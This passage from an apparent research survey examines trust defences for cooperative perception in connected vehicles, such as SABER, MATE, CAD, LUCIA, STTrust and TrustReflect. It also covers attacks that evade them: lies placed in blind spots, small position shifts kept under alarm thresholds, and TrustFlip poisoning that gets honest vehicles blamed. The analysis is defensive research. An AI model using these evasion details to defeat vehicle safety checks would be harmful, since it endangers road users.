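The paper's first result is that evidence about other objects cannot directly change a pair's score, provided that the pair's reference, report history, starting trust and screening stay fixed. The other results concern whether that score falls far enough. Let $\eta$ be the threshold for flagging a participant, $\mu$ its broad trust when the examination began, and $\kappa$ the weight of that starting value. Let $U$ and $V$ be the pair's good and bad evidence after forgetting, but before multiplication by $\lambda$. The pair's score is below the threshold exactly when

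$$\lambda\bigl[\eta V-(1-\eta)U\bigr] > \kappa(\mu-\eta).$$

If the pair is still under examination at that point, SABER flags the participant.

A second condition states how much contradiction is enough. Suppose the attacker's pair is still under examination when the attack ends. Take a set of admitted observations whose consistency is at most $v_a$, where $v_a$ is below both 1/2 and $\theta$, the level under which SABER applies its negative bias $\nu\ge1$. Let $L$ be their number after forgetting, and $U_0$ and $V_0$ the pair's remaining evidence. SABER flags the attacker if

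$$\lambda\bigl\{\eta(V_0+Ly_a)-(1-\eta)(U_0+Lx_a)\bigr\} > \kappa(\mu-\eta),$$

$$x_a=\frac{\nu v_a}{\nu+1}, \qquad y_a=\frac{(1-2v_a)\,\nu^2(1-v_a)}{\nu+1}.$$

The experiments use $\eta$ = 0.1. With that value, the invented values $\mu$ = 0.9, $\kappa$ = 10, $\lambda$ = 5, $\nu$ = 3 and $v_a$ = 0.1, and no other evidence, the condition requires $L$ to be at least 17. If SABER discounts its evidence by 5% per frame, this takes 37 frames of uninterrupted contradiction. If it discounts by 10%, $L$ can never exceed 10, so the condition fails however long the contradiction lasts. The attacker's trust might still fall below the threshold, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

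The comparison with MATE assumes an attacked and a clean version of the same scene, with the same sensor data and visibility declarations. Suppose that in the attacked version SABER's second stage lowers the attacker's trust by at least $c$ more than MATE alone, with probability at least $1-\xi$. Suppose also that in the clean version any pair is under examination with probability at most $\gamma$, and that the expected extra reduction is then at most $C$. If

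$$(1-\xi)\,c > \gamma\,C,$$

the attack lowers trust more in SABER than in MATE, on average.

Another theorem compares the attacker with an honest participant in the same scene. Write a pair's score as

$$f(\mu,U,V)=\frac{\kappa\mu+\lambda U}{\kappa+\lambda(U+V)}.$$

For one of the attacker's pairs under examination, assume $\mu\le\bar\mu_a$, $U\le\bar U_a$ and $V\ge\underline V_a$. For the honest participant, assume a broad trust of at least $m_b$ and, for every pair under examination, $\mu\ge\underline\mu_b$, $U\ge\underline U_b$ and $V\le\bar V_b$. The honest participant's final trust then exceeds the attacker's by at least

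$$\min\bigl\{m_b,\;\underline\mu_b,\;f(\underline\mu_b,\underline U_b,\bar V_b)\bigr\} - f(\bar\mu_a,\bar U_a,\underline V_a).$$

If the attacker's assumptions fail with probability at most $\xi_a$ and the honest participant's with probability at most $\xi_b$, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\xi_a-\xi_b$. The bound guarantees a separation only if the difference is positive.

The last result bounds the increase in false alarms over MATE. Suppose the attacker's final trust is at most $u$ with probability at least $1-\xi_a$. Let $\eta_M$ be MATE's threshold, and let $\delta$ bound the probability that an honest participant passes it but loses more than $p$ in trust during SABER's second stage. If $u<\eta_M-p$, any fixed threshold $\eta$ with $u<\eta\le\eta_M-p$ detects the attacker with probability at least $1-\xi_a$ and adds at most $\delta$ to MATE's false-positive rate.

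These are all assumptions about the accumulated evidence, and according to the paper, they do not follow from a participant being honest or malicious. An honest vehicle that wrongly appears to have a clear view accumulates as much bad evidence $V$ as a liar, so it violates the assumptions about honest participants.

### Learning how to weigh the witnesses

MATE and SABER combine agreements and contradictions by fixed rules. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems*, train a neural network to do it instead. Their method, NeST-Bayes, builds a graph for each robot, its neighbours and the objects they report. The links record whether a robot reported an object or missed it within its field of view, and whether two robots agree or contradict each other. The network passes information along these links, so a robot's score can depend on how reliable the robots that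 contradict it appear to be. In every frame, the network gives each robot and object a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the method adds $s$ to $\alpha$ and $1-s$ to $\beta$.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 simulated scenarios without obstacles. They report that, against aggressive attackers, 98.8% of the robots the network trusted were honest (precision), and it trusted 93.8% of the honest robots (recall). They also report precision and recall for objects.

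Cautious attackers were harder to identify. They mostly invented objects that their neighbours already seemed to support, and deleted ones that no other robot confirmed. NeST-Bayes's precision in deciding which robots to trust was 86.5%, barely above the 85.1% from trusting every robot. Together with the recall of 92.5%, this implies that about four in five attackers remained trusted. NeST-Bayes still raised precision for objects from 88.3% to 97.0%, so it could reject many false objects without identifying the robots that invented them.

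The harder test used a simulated warehouse where shelves and walking workers blocked many views, and two of the five robots sent deliberately false information. Wang and colleagues ran 100 scenarios without retraining the network.

| Method | Robots, precision / recall | Objects, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trust everybody | 60.0% / 100% | 71.4% / 100% |
| Same links, fixed rules | 87.7% / 61.3% | 87.7% / 81.6% |
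| NeST-Bayes | 92.5% / 92.0% | 97.3% / 85.0% |

MATE reached 67.0% precision and 38.1% recall for objects. The precision had a standard deviation of 47.3 points, which is what 100% precision in 67 scenarios and 0% in 33 would produce. Wang and colleagues score precision as zero when a method trusts no robot, so MATE probably rejected every robot in about a third of the scenarios.

NeST-Bayes was tested under easier conditions than a car would face at a junction. It used a known warehouse layout to work out which views were blocked, and the robots' reported positions were authentic even when their object lists were false. Honest detectors missed only 1% to 5% of visible objects, compared with the 9% to 33% that Liu and colleagues measured for cars. The simulation also drew these misses at random, so it contained few of the persistent honest errors that most resemble attacks.

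## How an attacker uses the ambiguity, in both directions

Since a lasting honest error can leave the same evidence as a lie, an attacker can exploit the ambiguity in two ways. It can lie only where nothing contradicts the lie, so a consistency check finds no conflict. Or it can create a conflict in which an honest vehicle looks like the liar.

### Lies where the ego vehicle cannot check

A collaborator is most useful where the ego vehicle cannot see, but there the ego vehicle also has nothing to compare the message with. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this verification asymmetry in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*. At the junction, the most valuable part of B's message is its report about the patch behind the van. The ego vehicle could check a report about the open road in front of it, but would hardly need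 one.

Pretend Benign, an attack first published in 2025, exploits this asymmetry. Its false message agrees with the ego vehicle's own data where those data are reliable, and departs from the truth where they are weak or missing. The original version required access to the victim's perception model, but the November 2026 version does not. Lin and colleagues tested the newer version against ROBOSAC and FLD, a defence that compares features. The table gives the share of false messages that each defence accepted.

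| Dataset | ROBOSAC | FLD |
|---|---|---|
| OPV2V (simulated) | 100% | 97.6% |
| V2XSet (simulated) | 96.1% | 82.1% |
| V2V4Real (real recordings) | 97.8% | 100% |

On OPV2V, with the same perception model, three standard attacks that ignore what the ego vehicle can check never got past either defence. The new attack lowered AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 91% to 61%. AP would have been 89% if the ego vehicle had rejected only the attacker.

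With another fusion method, the original Pretend Benign attack lowered AP to 62% without a defence and to 46% with ROBOSAC. ROBOSAC accepted the attacker in 99.7% of cases, so the extra loss must come from leaving out honest collaborators. This fits the weakness of ROBOSAC's similarity measure, which penalises honest messages for adding objects that the ego vehicle could not detect.

The attacker achieved the near-perfect rates when it received the features of all participants. When it had only its own data and the vehicles' relative positions, the share of messages that passed FLD on OPV2V fell from 97.6% to 37.3%. But an insider normally receives the others' features, because the system exists to share them.

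Additional vehicles help because one may see what another cannot. CAD therefore compares occupancy maps from all participants. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* tested CAD against false data about areas that the participants collectively cover poorly. For invented objects, CAD's "defence success rate" fell to 32.0%, from 83.5% with an earlier attack, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 9.1%. For removed objects, the success rate fell only from 90.1% to 78.2%. The drop was probably smaller because an attacker can choose where to invent a car but can remove one only from where it actually is, and honest vehicles may well have mapped that place. The paper also notes that sharing maps for verification shows an insider which areas nobody else covers.

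Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, argue that lies in blind spots are hard to detect but do little harm, because blind spots tend to be far away. In the Pretend Benign example they examined, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim. This may well be true of most blind spots, but a lie at that distance can still do harm. The hidden patch at the junction is 30 metres ahead, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers that in 2.2 seconds.

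### What STTrust expects of an honest vehicle

Lin and colleagues also propose STTrust, a defence against such lies. It first checks the current frame. The collaborator's features must resemble the ego vehicle's where both show objects, and the areas the two mark as occupied by objects must have an IoU above 0.1.

The next check compares the area that the collaborator marked in the previous frame with the area marked now. The software corrects the earlier area for the movement of the ego vehicle and of the objects, then measures the overlap (IoU) between the two. An IoU of at least 0.45 is good, 0.30 or less is a hard anomaly, and anything between is a soft anomaly. Failing the current-frame check also counts as a hard anomaly.

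STTrust keeps a history for each identity. A new collaborator needs five good results in a row before the ego vehicle uses its data. One hard anomaly suspends the collaborator until it has produced at least four good results in a row, and ten hard anomalies in a row exclude it permanently.

Lin and colleagues tested the parts separately on OPV2V against three versions of Pretend Benign.

| Checks in use | Attackers rejected | Honest collaborators accepted |
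|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | Almost none | Nearly 100% |
| With motion, pass or fail | 80.9% to 91.7% | About 71% |
| With motion, graded | 38.5% to 80.3% | 94.0% to 95.9% |
| With graded motion and identity history | 95.1% to 100% | About 70% |

The full version detects nearly all of these attacks but also rejects three in ten honest collaborators. Rejecting them barely lowers AP, presumably because another vehicle usually detects the same objects. AP is 88% with STTrust, one point lower than when only the attacker is rejected. But if STTrust rejects the only vehicle that can see the pedestrian, no other vehicle can supply the missing detection.

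STTrust restored AP completely on V2V4Real, but the attacker was the only collaborator, as in MADE's test on DAIR-V2X. Rejecting every message would therefore have worked equally well.

STTrust's rules imply that an honest vehicle sees much of what the ego vehicle sees. Suppose the ego vehicle detects 10 cars, a collaborator around the corner detects 20, and only two cars are in both sets. If all the cars cover similar areas, the IoU is 2/28, or 0.07, and the collaborator fails. Verification asymmetry here causes a false alarm, and the vehicle that adds the most new information is at particular risk of rejection.

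An honest vehicle must also know its own position precisely. In a separate test, STTrust accepted 72.6% of honest collaborators without position noise, but only 4.4% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. CAD's designers treated position errors of up to 0.2 metres as ordinary. With heading noise of 0.5°, STTrust accepted 0.1%. Losing one packet in ten reduced acceptance less, to 58.3%.

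Lin and colleagues consider the rejections under position noise reasonable because the noisy data added almost nothing to AP. But they measured AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7, which is strict about placement. A car reported 40 centimetres to one side of its true position has an IoU of 0.65 and counts as a miss, although the report would still be a useful warning. The test may also be harsher than real traffic. If it drew new noise for every frame, objects would jump between frames, which a slowly drifting satellite position would not cause.

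An attacker might try to look steadier by keeping its changes similar from frame to frame, or might attack only intermittently. STTrust still rejected at least 98.5% of the steadier attackers and at least 99.85% of the intermittent ones. Lin and colleagues caution that the first result does not extend to every attack designed to look consistent.

All these attacks alter many places at once. Judging by its formulas, STTrust would struggle to detect a lie about one pedestrian, because its motion check measures the overlap of everything the collaborator marks. Twenty cars cover about 170 square metres and a pedestrian covers 0.36, so a pedestrian who appears or disappears changes the overlap by about 0.2%.

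### Errors too small to raise an alarm

A false report can also go undetected if its error is no larger than those a defence has to tolerate. Zhang and colleagues studied false messages that shift a real car slightly instead of inventing or removing one. Suppose a message shifts a car 4.5 metres long and 1.9 metres wide sideways by half a metre. The shifted box conflicts with an honest occupancy map over a strip of 2.25 square metres, below the threshold of about 2.7 square metres that Zhang and colleagues give for CAD. The old and new boxes have an IoU of 0.58, so software with a matching threshold of 0.5 treats them as the same car. SABER matches boxes at an IoU of 0.3 and would also record the false report as agreement.

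The change affects an even smaller share of the features. In the models that Zhang and colleagues studied, the shift alters about 50 of the roughly 140,000 cells in the feature grid. LUCIA's trust score changed by less than 0.02 on average.

A half-metre error in one frame rarely matters, but an error that grows steadily looks like movement. If a car in the next lane appears to drift half a metre in one second, software that extends this motion for three more seconds will predict another 1.5 metres of drift, which can put the car in the ego vehicle's lane. In closed-loop driving simulations, such errors caused unnecessary braking in 75% of the scenarios designed to provoke it. They increased the collision risk in 40% of the scenarios where the false reports moved an approaching car away from the ego vehicle's path. CAD, ROBOSAC, MATE, LUCIA and MADE each detected fewer than 13% of the attacks.

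Lowering the thresholds would flag more of these shifts, but also more honest errors. An uncorrected delay of 100 milliseconds can cause a larger conflict at the front of a moving car. A receiver could instead check whether the sender's other objects have shifted too, as they would if the sender's estimate of its own position were wrong. This check would clear some honest vehicles, but not one whose detector has seen only the rear of a lorry and misjudged the lorry's length.

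Zhang and colleagues' defence, PoseGuard, examines the features around individual objects that matter to the driving decision. It detected 58% to 84% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 5%. This is a large improvement, but if one case in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

### An honest witness made to look guilty

In the opposite kind of attack, an attacker places an object in the road scene that looks different from different sides, so that one honest vehicle (the victim) misses it while others detect it. Nobody sends a false message. The victim truthfully reports what its detector found, but the defence lowers its trust score or excludes it. Liu and colleagues call this adversarial trust poisoning and named their version TrustFlip.

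A test in May 2026 used 430 OPV2V scenes of ten frames each, replacing an ordinary car with one of three test objects and choosing the victim at random. With PointPillars, a victim working alone missed the most effective object in 90.8% of frames, compared with 9.2% for the ordinary car. At least one other vehicle detected the object in 61.4% of frames, compared with 74.6% for the ordinary car. The object was therefore somewhat harder for the other vehicles to detect and much harder for the victim.

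The next table shows how often each defence penalised the victim. Each row gives the result for the most effective of the three objects. Attentive Fusion and Where2comm are intermediate fusion methods.

| Defence | Ordinary car | Test object |
|---|---|---|
| MATE, with PointPillars | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| MATE, with PIXOR | 19.7% | 42.9% |
| MADE, with Attentive Fusion | 9.9% | 52.1% |
| MADE, with Where2comm | 9.9% | 46.0% |
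| LUCIA, with Attentive Fusion | 31.7% | 39.1% |
| LUCIA, with Where2comm | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| CAD, with PointPillars | Not reported | 50.8% |
| CAD, with PIXOR | Not reported | 47.7% |

MATE's rise from 12.93% to 87.76% is the study's main result. MATE adds up evidence over the ten frames, so it penalises a victim most heavily for repeatedly missing the same object. LUCIA appears more resistant, although it already penalised about a third of the victims when the scene contained only an ordinary car.

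CAD's figures, by contrast, count frames in which CAD reported a conflict at the object's location. These alarms are correct, because the vehicles' maps do disagree there. The software makes a mistake when it treats the conflict as proof that the victim falsified its data.

ROBOSAC rarely excluded the victim at any tested threshold from 0.3 to 0.8, because one missing car hardly changes the similarity score. A stricter threshold made ROBOSAC slightly more vulnerable.

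Averaged over all scenes, TrustFlip lowered AP moderately, by at most 6.0 percentage points. In scenes that Liu and colleagues selected to favour the attacker, up to 91% of victims were penalised and AP fell by up to 13 points. They also calculated that excluding the victim from every frame would lower AP by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the model. These figures do not show whether the victim was the only vehicle that could detect a particular pedestrian.

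Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the perception model, the defence and its thresholds in advance. This is a strong assumption for the defence, but a weaker one for the model if every vehicle carries a copy. But the attacker does not need to take over a vehicle or hold a valid key, so measures that keep outsiders off the network do not prevent the attack.

### Does sensitivity always bring false blame?

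Liu and colleagues infer a "sensitivity-attribution dilemma" from these results. A defence that reacts strongly to an error about one object can catch a vehicle that falsifies a single object, but an attacker can also turn that defence against an honest vehicle. Ignoring such errors makes a defence resistant to TrustFlip, but it then misses the falsifying vehicle. They describe this as a tendency among the defences they studied, not a law.

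*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, a later paper that introduced SABER, measured how well several defences detect an attacker who deletes a single object in intermediate fusion on OPV2V. The table compares those results with TrustFlip's highest rates. This is only a rough test, because the two studies used different thresholds for MATE and TrustFlip tested MATE in late fusion.

| Defence | Attackers detected | Honest vehicles flagged in the same test | Victims penalised with TrustFlip |
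|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 3.9% | 3.5% | Few |
| LUCIA | 30.0% | 27.7% | 57.5% |
| MATE | 94.7% | 26.0% | 87.8% |
| SABER | 85.9% | 1.3% | Not tested |

The three defences that both studies tested rank in the order the dilemma predicts. ROBOSAC's resistance is also less impressive than it looked, since it flags attackers about as rarely as honest vehicles. LUCIA is hardly better at detecting single deletions, because it is not sensitive to local changes. When the deletion disturbed the whole feature grid, LUCIA detected 90.9% of attackers, with 3.3% false positives.

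SABER detects most single-object deletions and rarely flags honest vehicles, so a detector can apparently be more sensitive to false reports about one object without flagging more honest vehicles. SABER does this partly by waiting to see whether an error persists, since most errors from honest vehicles do not.

TrustFlip produces lasting errors in honest vehicles' reports, and the SABER paper does not test its detector on such errors. In late fusion, an attacker's message with an object deleted is identical to an honest message from a vehicle that missed the object. If the other vehicles' reports and all declared fields of view are also the same, SABER has to give both senders the same score. It detected 90.3% of attackers who deleted one object for ten frames, so it would probably flag a large share of honest vehicles that missed one for equally long.

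Liu and colleagues ran this comparison for MATE, though for a different purpose. They removed only one car detection from the victim's report, which produces the same message a liar would send. MATE penalised the victim in 98.3% of cases. One can read this figure as a detection rate or as a rate of false blame, depending on who removed the detection.

SABER might be more exposed than MATE in one respect, because it removes evidence dilution. That dilution lets a liar hide in MATE, but it also helps to protect an honest vehicle that keeps missing one car, since Liu and colleagues found that correct reports about other cars can offset an isolated error. SABER also excludes a participant's own reports from the reference, but this doesn't help because with TrustFlip the other vehicles really do detect the object.

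TrustFlip's effect is less regular than a deliberate deletion, because the victim still detected the object in about 9% of frames and the other vehicles often missed it. With the invented values from the earlier cumulative-sum example, the victim's occasional detections would slow the sum's average rise only from 1.61 to 1.41 per frame, so it would still reach the threshold of 5 in about four frames. The other vehicles' misses would matter more, because they lower SABER's confidence that the object exists and so reduce the weight of the victim's omission. SABER's false-blame rate could therefore be well below 90%, but this would have to be tested.

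SABER's results are weak evidence that lasting honest errors add up. When the attack period grew from 10 frames to 20, its false-positive rate in late fusion rose from 3.5% to 6.8% for removed objects and from 5.6% to 7.5% for invented ones. In intermediate fusion, the rate stayed below 2%.

The dilemma is therefore avoidable for brief or random errors, because a better statistical method can separate them from sustained lies. For a lasting error about one object, the dilemma applies to any defence that must decide whom to blame and receives the same evidence whether the sender is mistaken or lying. Asking for more data helps only if a liar could not send the same data. Suppose C sent its occupancy map along with its object list. The map might show something standing on the patch even though the list is empty. An honest C whose detector missed the pedestrian would send this, but so could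 a lying C that deleted the pedestrian from the list and left the map unchanged. The map would still warn the ego vehicle that the patch may be occupied, but it would not settle whether C lied. TrustReflect, the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, also avoids deciding whom to blame, by letting a vehicle mark a disputed region so that the defence leaves it out of the trust calculation.

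## Masking, down-weighting and excluding: what each response achieves

A receiver can respond to a conflict by leaving the disputed region out of the trust calculation, as TrustReflect does, by changing what its map shows for the region, or by relying less on the sender. The downside of each response depends on whether the conflict came from an attack or an honest disagreement, which the receiver usually does not know.

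| Response | If the conflict was innocent | If it was an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the region unknown | The receiver loses a correct report about the region | The lie no longer counts as fact, but the sender can lie elsewhere |
| Leave the region out of trust scoring | Honest senders keep their trust, and their data still count | The liar keeps its trust, and its false data still count |
| Leave the sender's data on the region out of fusion | The receiver loses anything that only this sender detected there | An invented object disappears, but a deleted one returns only if somebody else reports it |
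| Reduce the sender's weight | Correct reports count for less, often everywhere | The lie is weaker but may still decide the result |
| Drop the sender | The receiver loses everything that only this sender detected | The lies stop, and so do the sender's true reports |

At the junction, where B reports a pedestrian and C reports none, dropping B removes the pedestrian from the combined detections, while dropping C leaves nothing to contradict B's report, whether or not it is true.

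### Marking the region unknown

CAD, the defence that compares occupancy maps, takes disputed ground out of the merged map. With the ego vehicle as number 0 and $\varepsilon_{\text{occ}}$ as the conflicted area, Zhang and colleagues define the merged occupied and free areas as

$$S'_O = S_O^{(0)} \cup \Bigl(\bigcup_{i\ge 1} S_O^{(i)} - \varepsilon_{\text{occ}} - S_F^{(0)}\Bigr), \qquad S'_F = S_F^{(0)} \cup \Bigl(\bigcup_{i\ge 1} S_F^{(i)} - \varepsilon_{\text{occ}} - S_O^{(0)}\Bigr).$$

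The merged map keeps the ego vehicle's areas unchanged. It includes other vehicles' areas only where no vehicle contradicts them, and all other ground is unknown.

If B's map labels the patch occupied and C's map labels it free, the merged map labels it unknown. CAD also raises an alert for the region, but it may be unable to resolve the conflict. Zhang and colleagues mention majority voting as a way to find the attacker, but warn that it works poorly unless honest vehicles dominate the road. At the junction, voting can't identify the attacker because B and C are tied at one vote each.

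The unknown label also disables CAD's second check, which compares the merged map with the boxes from collaborative perception. Suppose C is the attacker in a system with intermediate fusion. Its false features delete the pedestrian from the fused result, and its false map cancels B's "occupied" label. The second check then has no occupied area to compare with the boxes, so the alert from the first check is the only warning left. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) criticises CAD because an attacker can create a conflict on purpose to leave the attacked area unchecked.

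Zhang and colleagues argue that a sender attempting this kind of attack exposes itself immediately if it contradicts the ego vehicle's own map. But this protects only ground that the ego vehicle can see, and it depends on the ego vehicle's sensor being uncompromised. CAD stops trusting the ego vehicle's map only if a separate detector finds tampering with that vehicle's lidar. If an attacker fires laser pulses at the lidar and the detector misses the attack, the false points enter the merged map, and honest vehicles that contradict them look like attackers.

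### Reducing a sender's weight

LUCIA, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, keeps every sender but changes how much each contributes to intermediate fusion. If $X_i$ is vehicle $i$'s pooled and normalised feature grid, its trust score is

$$T_i = 1-\frac{e^{D_i}}{\sum_k e^{D_k}}, \qquad D_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert X_i-X_j\rVert_1.$$

The fractions that the formula subtracts always add up to 1, so it lowers the scores by a total of 1 even when every vehicle is honest. Three vehicles in perfect agreement each score 0.67. Two vehicles each score 0.5 however much they disagree, because the distance between them is the same in both directions. If two attackers stand out equally, neither can score below 0.5.

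This last property may help explain why, as He and colleagues found, LUCIA is strong against one attacker but degrades sharply against several. Their method, GLST, gave attackers a mean trust of 0.02 and honest vehicles 0.32.

At each grid cell, the fusion network calculates an attention score for every vehicle and turns the scores into weights. LUCIA multiplies each attention score by the vehicle's trust score $T_i$, multiplies the resulting weight by $T_i$ again, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose three vehicles have equal attention scores of 1 and trust scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. LUCIA changes their weights from 33% each to 47%, 47% and 5%.

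If C is the vehicle weighted at 5%, B's pedestrian stands out more clearly in the fused features. If B is weighted at 5%, the pedestrian may disappear from them, and the planner receives no sign that any vehicle reported one. Because the trust score applies to the whole grid, B also loses influence over undisputed areas.

Wang and colleagues accept that trust falls when a vehicle's view overlaps little with the others'. They argue that a message so different from the rest is either alarming or less useful, for example because the sender is far away. But at the junction, B's message is most useful where the ego vehicle sees nothing.

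Their results show the same weakness. They tested LUCIA on OPV2V against their own attack, SOMBRA, which deletes a chosen object by drawing the fusion network's attention to the attacker's features. With LUCIA, the ego vehicle still detected the target in 86% to 95% of frames when the target was in its own view and 38% to 72% when it was not, depending on the fusion method. Removing the attacker's influence cannot restore an object that no honest vehicle detected.

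Average precision (AP) is misleading in this test. With one fusion method, the SOMBRA attack deleted its target in about 99% of frames, but AP only fell from 91% to 90%. The LUCIA defence recovered the target in 94% of frames when it was in view and 53% when it was out of view, but AP fell to 84%, probably because LUCIA had also reduced the weight of the attacker's other, still useful data to zero.

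### Reweighting single points

RCDM, a method from July 2026, weights individual points instead of whole vehicles. In *Plug-and-Play Reweighting for Resilient Collaborative Decision-Making in Connected Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a network that receives lidar points from several vehicles and decides whether the ego vehicle should brake. They train the network on clean data and add the reweighting only at inference time, so the network needs no retraining.

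For each point $i$, the network combines the features of its nearest neighbours. RCDM measures how far each neighbour's features lie from the combined result, a distance $r_{ij}$, and finds the median distance $c$. It then finds the median absolute deviation $d$, which is the median of $|r_{ij}-c|$ (with a small minimum to avoid division by zero). The neighbour's attention weight is multiplied by

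$$w_{ij}=\Bigl(\max\Bigl\{1-\Bigl(\frac{r_{ij}-c}{kd}\Bigr)^2,\,0\Bigr\}\Bigr)^2,$$

where $k$ sets the tolerance. Take five neighbours at distances 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.0, with $k$ = 5. The median is 1.2 and $d$ is 0.1, so the first four have weights between 0.71 and 1, and the last has a weight of zero.

RCDM does not require the ego vehicle to be honest, and it can ignore a few bad points without losing the rest of a message. But it gives more weight to points that agree with most of their neighbours. If only B covers the patch, all the points there come from B, so a carefully invented pedestrian may not look unusual. If C's points from bare road outnumber B's points from a real pedestrian, the pedestrian's points may lose their weight. Each vehicle also sends only 128 representative points, which may include very few from a pedestrian.

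Liu, Liu and colleagues simulated three situations with a hidden vehicle. The table shows the share of correct braking decisions. The attack shifts points by up to a metre in each coordinate, in whichever direction makes the network less likely to brake.

| Situation | No attack, without / with reweighting | One collaborator attacked | All vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 94% / 98% | 90% / 97% | 68% / 95% |
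| Left turn | 73% / 83% | 68% / 79% | 43% / 68% |
| Another car runs a red light | 54% / 60% | 51% / 58% | 41% / 47% |

In the left-turn and red-light scenarios, reweighting helped about as much without an attack as with one dishonest collaborator, so much of the benefit seems to come from suppressing ordinary inconsistencies. The attacks distorted many points at once, and none added or deleted a single object.

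### The price of dropping a sender

Liu and colleagues, who developed TrustFlip and TrustReflect, measured the harm of excluding an honest vehicle by removing one from every frame of the OPV2V scenes, with no attack in progress.

| Detector or fusion method | AP with everybody | AP without one honest vehicle | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR, late fusion | 66.6% | 61.7% | 4.8 |
| PointPillars, late fusion | 85.8% | 75.4% | 10.4 |
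| Attentive Fusion | 88.6% | 78.0% | 10.6 |
| Where2comm | 84.7% | 75.2% | 9.5 |

A defence that only occasionally excludes honest vehicles loses much less AP on average. MADE wrongly marked the chosen vehicle in 9.9% of unattacked frames. If those frames were typical, dropping the vehicle in each of them would lower overall AP by about one point. But at the junction, wrongly excluding B even once removes the only report of the pedestrian.

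Reducing a vehicle's weight can sacrifice less accuracy than excluding it. When Liu and colleagues deleted one car from an honest vehicle's report, MATE nearly always penalised that vehicle, but AP was 84.5%, compared with 87.1% in the test with an ordinary car. MATE uses trust as a fusion weight, so the vehicle's other detections still counted.

For MATE, Hallyburton and Pajic also propose flagging or removing an object whose own trust score is low, without taking action against the sender. Flagging is safer, because removing a pedestrian whose presence is in doubt makes the software treat that space as empty. If the only evidence comes from B and C, and they are equally trusted, the pedestrian's score stays at 0.5, which gives no reason to flag or remove it.

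### TrustReflect, step by step

TrustReflect, the proposed remedy for TrustFlip, relies on honest vehicles to report their own doubts. The procedure has four steps.

1. Each vehicle runs the deployed defence on its own output, as if it were checking somebody else's.
2. If the result crosses the threshold for a malicious sender, the vehicle finds the region responsible.
3. It attaches a trust mask to its message, which declares that region uncertain for the current frame.
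4. Receivers leave the masked region out when they calculate the vehicle's trust score.

How a vehicle finds the region to mask depends on the defence. With MATE, it compares its own objects with the merged list and masks any it should have detected but did not. With CAD, it masks cells where its occupancy map disagrees with a single-vehicle baseline. With LUCIA and MADE, it masks cells where its features differ too much from a reconstruction.

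Suppose C is honest but its detector misses the pedestrian. C learns from the merged list that another agent reported a person in its field of view, so it masks that patch. MATE then stops counting the omission against C, and B's report stays in the list. The ego vehicle keeps both the pedestrian detection and C's view of the side street, which is the best outcome available.

In the experiments, a vehicle had to disagree with the majority for two consecutive frames before its mask took effect. The mask then lasted until the end of the ten-frame sequence. The table shows how often each defence penalised the honest victim in OPV2V. Ranges cover the three test objects, and the last column gives the change in AP from adding the masks.

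| Defence | Victim penalised, no masks | Victim penalised, with masks | Change in AP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, PointPillars | 34.0–87.8% | 16.0–28.6% | −1.1 to +0.9 |
| MATE, PIXOR | 42.9% | 21.8–24.5% | −0.2 to +0.3 |
| CAD, PointPillars | 50.8% | 0.5% | +3.2 |
| CAD, PIXOR | 47.7% | 0.5% | +2.1 |
| LUCIA, Attentive Fusion | 27.1–39.1% | 7.9–9.6% | +2.0 to +5.9 |
| LUCIA, Where2comm | 34.7–57.5% | 9.8–11.6% | +0.8 to +1.8 |
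| MADE, Attentive Fusion | 16.3–52.1% | 9.2–11.5% | +0.2 to +1.7 |
| MADE, Where2comm | 16.8–46.0% | 6.0–11.0% | +0.3 to +1.3 |

Liu and colleagues report that masking reduces false blame by 35% to 100%. MATE still penalises the victim in about 16% to 29% of cases. The upper figure is more than twice the 12.9% it reached with an ordinary car and no masks. One likely reason is that MATE accumulates evidence, so what it records before the mask begins still counts.

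CAD's figures count the conflicts it reports at the object's location, and the mask makes it ignore conflicts there, so its near-perfect result is less impressive than it looks. The maps still disagree, but CAD no longer reports the disagreement. The gain in AP is real, because in this test CAD dropped whichever vehicle it marked, and the masks prevented that.

The masks also reduced false blame for ordinary disagreements, in scenes that contained only an ordinary car. LUCIA's rate with Attentive Fusion fell from 31.7% to 9.4%. MATE's rate with PointPillars fell from 12.9% to 9.5%, although its AP dropped by 0.1 points.

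### What a dishonest sender can do with a mask

Masking a patch does not reveal which sender is lying or what is on the patch. Liu and colleagues tested TrustReflect with honest senders and deceptive objects, so their results do not show how many lying senders a defence would still catch once masks were available.

An attacker can use masks to spread false data unless receivers also leave the masked region out of fusion. Liu and colleagues argue that fusion would exclude this data, but their instructions for each defence and their description of the experiments cover only the trust calculation. If receivers apply the mask only there, B can invent a pedestrian, mask that region and remain trusted while the invented box enters the fused picture.

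Leaving masked data out of fusion removes that invented pedestrian, but it can also remove a real one. Suppose B is honest and detects a pedestrian that C and a fourth vehicle, D, both miss. B disagrees with the majority, so it masks the patch, and the only correct report is left out of fusion.

A compromised vehicle can still withhold information under either rule. If C deletes the pedestrian and masks the patch, it sends the same message as an honest C that missed the pedestrian and is unsure about the patch. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised vehicle could mask regions to avoid a penalty, but they place this outside their threat model.

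A receiver could lower its trust in a sender that masks regions too often. This would discourage constant masking, but it could also penalize an honest vehicle, which might need a mask in every frame if its detector struggles with a dark car ahead. An attacker targeting one pedestrian needs to mask only one region for a few seconds.

### Driving past an unknown region

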